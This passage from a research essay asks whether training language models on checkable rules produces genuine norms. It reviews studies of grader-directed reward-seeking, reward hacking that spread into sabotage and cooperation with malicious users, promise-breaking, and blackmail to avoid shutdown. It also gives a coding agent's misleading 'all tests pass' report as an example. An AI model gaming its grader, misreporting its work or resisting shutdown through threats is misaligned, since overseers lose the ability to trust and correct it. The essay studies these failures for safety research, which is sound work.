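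It is also unclear how far dishonesty spreads from one task to others. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning had nearly the same effects on other tasks as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted facts the models had learned led to little unrelated dishonesty. These results are hard to reconcile with the model that began giving false information more generally after training on obvious lies. Models may treat a plausible falsehood as an ordinary mistake, but an obvious one as evidence of how they are supposed to behave. If so, training on true answers to puzzles would do little to improve honesty, because a correct solution doesn't show whether its author would admit to a mistake.

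Self-report training is the best evidence that training on checkable data can improve honesty on tasks where answers aren't checked. It worked because the training data included falsehoods for the model to admit. The abstention studies show that training with automatic checkers can teach a model caution on the kinds of question the checkers mark. They don't yet show that, on other kinds, the model can tell which questions it should decline to answer. A more convincing self-report test would give the model an aim through training and confirm from its reasoning that it knows about the aim. It would not tell the model to keep the aim secret, because a model that then revealed it might only be disobeying the instruction.

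A model that passed could still mislead people. Anthropic notes in research on lie detectors that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. For example, a coding agent that switches off a failing test can truthfully report that all the remaining tests pass. It would admit the change if asked, but the user has no reason to ask.

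## Whether following rules becomes a norm

A coding agent that reports a disabled test before anyone asks is following a norm, because no checker requires the report. Training on checkable rules can't directly reward conduct like this, so the training helps only if the model learns the purpose of the rules and keeps acting on it when supervision ends.

### The argument from equal rewards

A model can earn the same reward by learning a rule's purpose, by doing whatever satisfies the checker, or by picking up a habit that happens to satisfy the rule. Researchers therefore can't use training scores to distinguish the three kinds of model, which behave differently only where the checker is absent or can't detect a violation.

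Suppose a bank's assistant must not reveal customers' phone numbers, and a script fails any response that contains a long string of digits. The table shows how three models with perfect training scores would treat a caller who wants another customer's number, assuming all three otherwise try to please the caller.

| What the model has learned | Ordinary request, script running | Request for the number in words | Model believes nothing is checking |
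|---|---|---|---|
| To protect customers' privacy | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| To avoid long strings of digits | Refuses | Gives the number | Refuses |
| To satisfy the script | Refuses | Gives the number | Gives the number |

A designer could extend the script to catch numbers written in words. The model that only avoids digits would then start to fail, and training could correct it, but the model that aims to satisfy the script would adjust and keep its perfect score. Extra checks are therefore much better at removing bad habits than at removing the aim of passing the check.

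The argument only limits what we can infer from a score. It doesn't show that a model has failed to learn the norm, or that training is equally likely to produce each of the three kinds of model. One kind may be easier to learn, or the model may already lean towards it before training starts.

### A coin and a hint

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Running right and seeking the coin had led to the same reward in every training level, and the agents had learned to run right. When the team moved the coin in even a few percent of the training levels, agents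 were much more likely to go for it, because running right no longer always led to the reward.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment on a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained it on arithmetic questions with four options, and the reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. Some runs had no hints. In the others, each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run.

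The team then gave each model 512 new questions with wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint named that option with how often it chose the same option when the hint named a different wrong one. Rates of 95% and 5%, for example, would give an influence of 0.9 for the hint.

Hints had almost no influence on models trained without them, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying those hints was no better than guessing. With more accurate hints, some models ended up following nearly every wrong hint, in one of three runs at 50% accuracy and in two of three at both 75% and 90%.

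The result at 50% is worse than we would expect from the argument about equal rewards, because the rewards were far from equal. Copying the hint was right half the time, while models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. The training algorithm may explain why the copying persisted. Once a model copies the hint in all eight of its responses to a question, all eight get the same reward, so nothing pushes the model towards doing the sum. Training cases that expose a bad habit may therefore fail to correct it if the habit is already established.

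#### How a trait spreads without a reward

Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use for the spread of traits under natural selection. Let s be the amount of a trait in a response, such as 1 if it follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which a training update changes that response's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

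Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the responses that become more likely tend to have the trait. The second term covers cases where the same response gets a different trait score after the update. It is zero for any trait that can be scored from the text alone, because the update doesn't change a response's text.

Suppose half of a model's responses follow the hint, and 75% of those are right, compared with 25% of the rest. Half of all responses are then right. If an update makes each right response 10% more likely and each wrong one 10% less likely, the share that follows the hint becomes

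0.375 × 1.1 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.525

The share of responses that followed the hint rose from 50% to 52.5%, although the reward did not include hint-following. It rose because those responses were right more often than the others.

The equation is true by definition, so the close match that Soubki and colleagues found between their estimates and the measured changes mainly shows that their sampling worked. They say the equation accounts for changes between checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) but doesn't forecast them. It still makes the argument from equal rewards more precise. If two motives earn the same reward, and updates depend on nothing else, the covariance is zero and training leaves both motives about as common as they were. The motive the model ends up with would then depend largely on what the model was like before training.

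Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows an unwanted trait. A program could detect hint-following by swapping the hint and checking whether the answer changes. Detecting a motive is much harder, because a response written to satisfy the checker may be identical to one written out of respect for the rule.

### What a model does for its grader

A *grader* is whatever scores a model's responses, such as a checker, a reward model or a safety test. *Reward-seeking* means choosing actions by what the model believes its grader rewards. A post accompanying the main study of this behaviour, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy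 the grader, and answered 4.

In the main study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages that presented the grader's preferences as established fact. They didn't just state the preferences in the prompt, because capable models may take this for a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, took it for a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

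They trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The measure is

gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the other party prefers it)

A model that uses the style 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second has a gap of 50 points. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The conflict matters because a model told only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to suit them.

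To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while gaps between the other parties changed little. The trend was clear on short programming tasks and weaker on some others. They examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. The flat gaps alone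 don't rule out better absorption, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap between them however well it had absorbed the documents.

#### Broken promises

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

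| What the documents describe | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was dishonest by default. It broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model had learned to keep promises. The team found a similar pattern in a task where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

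This is the closest thing to a direct test of the argument from equal rewards, because it changes what the model believes about the grader while keeping the task the same. It also supports the argument's conclusion, since good conduct in a test depended heavily on what the model thought the test rewarded. But the evidence is narrower than it first appears. The honesty experiments compare two checkpoints from one run, and the invented documents described situations much like the test. The released version of o3 also had safety training, which these checkpoints lacked.

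*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the original study's method to Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The replication was a course project on a single model, but it is a useful test because Olmo's training is well documented. The result suggests that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The amount of training, the tasks or the starting model could each explain the difference from o3, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

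Newer models show signs of something similar. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it, but in Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

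### Why more variety may not help

Larger collections of environments usually improved ability in the puzzle experiments, but they could make conduct worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

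Varied training environments weaken narrow habits and leave general strategies with less competition. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 problems. If the problems are split evenly across ten environments, a habit that works in only one environment can earn a reward on 1,000 problems. If they are split across 1,000 environments, it can earn a reward on only ten. The strategy of working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward on all 10,000 in both cases.

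An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. Even if a model rarely reasons about its reward at the start, enough variety can make such reasoning dominant by the end. On a log-log plot of variety against the starting probability of reward-seeking, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

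Variety helps ability for the same reason. But doing what the user intended also works in every environment where the checker is accurate, so variety should favour it as much as it favours reward-seeking. Variety can rule out some unintended strategies, as when moving the coin in CoinRun made running right fail. But no change to the tasks can make reward-seeking fail this way as long as the model correctly predicts what earns a reward. Højmark and colleagues make this point when they argue that wider training won't be enough.

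The two strategies may still differ in how well they work when the checker has faults. Reward-seeking then earns more reward, so training on varied tasks would favour it if a few of the checkers were weak, but not if they were all very reliable. The o3 results don't test this prediction, because the checkpoints differ in how long they trained, not in how many environments they trained on. A proper test would be to train copies of one model for equally long on different numbers of environments, then measure the gap in each copy.

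If variety can't determine which of the two results, the starting point matters more. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which reinforcement learning most strengthens the traits that were already common. Practice is one possible cause, since a model that usually acts on a motive gets better at acting on it, which earns more reward and makes the motive more common still. Whether honest bug reports succeeded depended on a similar competition between practice and reward.

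### How learned cheating spreads

When a rule and the reward conflict, a model can earn rewards by cheating, and the effects may reach well beyond the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real environments from Anthropic's own development where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage code, none of which the training had rewarded.

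After ordinary safety training on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Training on a narrow set of examples may therefore not fix a model's behavior in other settings.

When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*. The result is some of the best evidence that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns, because two models can earn rewards by the same tricks and behave very differently afterwards. A plausible explanation is that cheating against the developers' wishes makes the model more likely to defy them in other situations, while permitted cheating is just another way of following instructions.

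Later research supports the link between cheating and wider changes, with some reservations about the remedy. Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had independently trained to cheat. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, whose tendency to cheat was weaker. A preference about coding style has nothing to do with cheating, so the models had learned something more general than particular ways to cheat. These results show a wider tendency to please graders, but not the sabotage that Anthropic saw.

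Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting only partly solves the problem and can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations. Puria (2026) suggests a reason in *Puria's Shortform*. The method is meant to make the model cheat out of obedience rather than a desire for reward, but it might instead strengthen that desire and tie it to the kinds of environment where the prompt appeared. The model would then look reformed in most tests. This is speculation, but it could be tested with the contrastive measure by comparing the grader gap inside and outside those environments.

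The spread of cheating is weaker evidence than it seems that good habits, such as following rules, would spread too. Cheating is a clear sign of how a model treats its developers' wishes, but a response in valid JSON is not, because almost any model would produce one when asked. Training on rules may carry over further when following the rule means giving something up, as it does when a user pushes against it. That would fit the instruction hierarchy results, where training with conflicts improved safety far more than training on constraints alone.

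### Cases or reasons

Training can also address norms directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier research in which models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas and sometimes did something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy is to train the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well.

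According to the summary *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses to such dilemmas lowered the blackmail rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. The actions were the same in both sets, so the added deliberation made the difference. The reasons themselves may not explain the improvement, because the second set also gave the model practice at thinking before it acted, and that alone might prevent some blackmail.

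The team's "difficult advice" data resembled the test less. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives guidance, so the AI is under no threat and has nothing to gain. Three million tokens of this data improved the model as much as about 85 million tokens that imitated the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit of its conduct, which covers many situations unlike the blackmail test.

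The audit matters more than the blackmail rate. Anthropic had already brought that rate close to zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by training on imitations of the test, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. This shows that a model can score almost perfectly on one kind of dilemma and still behave badly elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the training data was responsible, because the models differ in many other ways.

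Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents don't contain the test dilemmas or the right answers to them, so some of what the model read about its values must have affected its choices. A 19% rate is still alarming for a model with access to people's email.

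The team thinks the advice data works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. This is plausible, but the advice data also differs from the test-like data in its subjects and in the model's role. Training a copy on equally varied advice that tells users what to do without explaining why would help separate these possible causes.

#### How far the training reaches

Other evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the better training data had evidently not solved the problem. The two accounts are compatible, because one method can carry over better than another and still not carry over far.

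In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery, and measured progress on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for tests can therefore improve conduct beyond them. One likely reason is that each method had to do well on several benchmarks at once while preserving the model's other abilities, which rules out many narrow fixes. The study covers only problems that researchers already know how to measure, which usually excludes norms that nobody checks.

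A reward-seeking model that recognised any of these audits as a test would behave well in it, so even a good result on unfamiliar dilemmas does not refute the argument from equal rewards. Reading the model's written reasoning may also become less helpful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and his team now prioritises detecting misconduct from a model's internal activity.

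### Rules with reasons attached

Someone who favours generated data can accept most of this and reply that the rules were never meant to work alone. A developer could explain what each rule is for, then train the model on thousands of checkable tasks so that it applies the rule more reliably than it would from the explanation alone. For example, a model that has been trained on text about customers' privacy may still fail to protect it halfway through a long conversation, and practice against persistent callers could help.

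The theory of training gives this reply some support. If different motives would earn the same rewards, teaching reasons beforehand could make one motive more common, and practice would then strengthen it. On this view, the reasons should come before the practice. Kutasov and colleagues' results fit this in one respect, since models that were better behaved before reinforcement learning remained better behaved than the others throughout it. Inoculation prompting also shows that a few words about the purpose of a task can change what a model learns from the same rewards.

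The reply's main weakness is that a checker still can't detect whether the model uses the reasons. A response that recites the purpose of the privacy rule but ignores it earns as much reward as one that applies it. If a language model also graded the explanations, the trained model might learn to write explanations that the grader scores highly.

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) show how easily a model's stated reasons can shift. They fine-tuned three models with 9 to 12 billion parameters on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, or on reversed versions of those rules. Models trained on the reversed rules began to justify their choices by self-interest, but a system prompt could suppress this or bring it out. The reversed rules differed from the originals mainly in being more self-interested, so the models may have learned a style of justification rather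 than a motive. Training on good reasons could likewise change only how models justify their choices.

Nobody appears to have properly tested training on rules together with the reasons for them. The models in *Teaching Claude Why* were trained with both reasons and reinforcement learning, but the published comparisons don't show whether rule data added anything. A direct test would train four copies of one model for the same length of time: one on checkable rules, one on explanations of what the rules are for, one on the explanations followed by the rules, and one on unrelated tasks. The rules' wording would sometimes need to conflict with their purpose, as when a word limit leaves no room for a safety warning.

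The researchers would then test each copy on cases that no checker had covered, and retest it on the same cases after changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did. A copy that had learned the norm would include the warning whatever it believed the grader rewarded. The rule data would be worth adding only if the copy trained on both the rule data and the explanations included the warning more reliably than the copy trained on the explanations alone.
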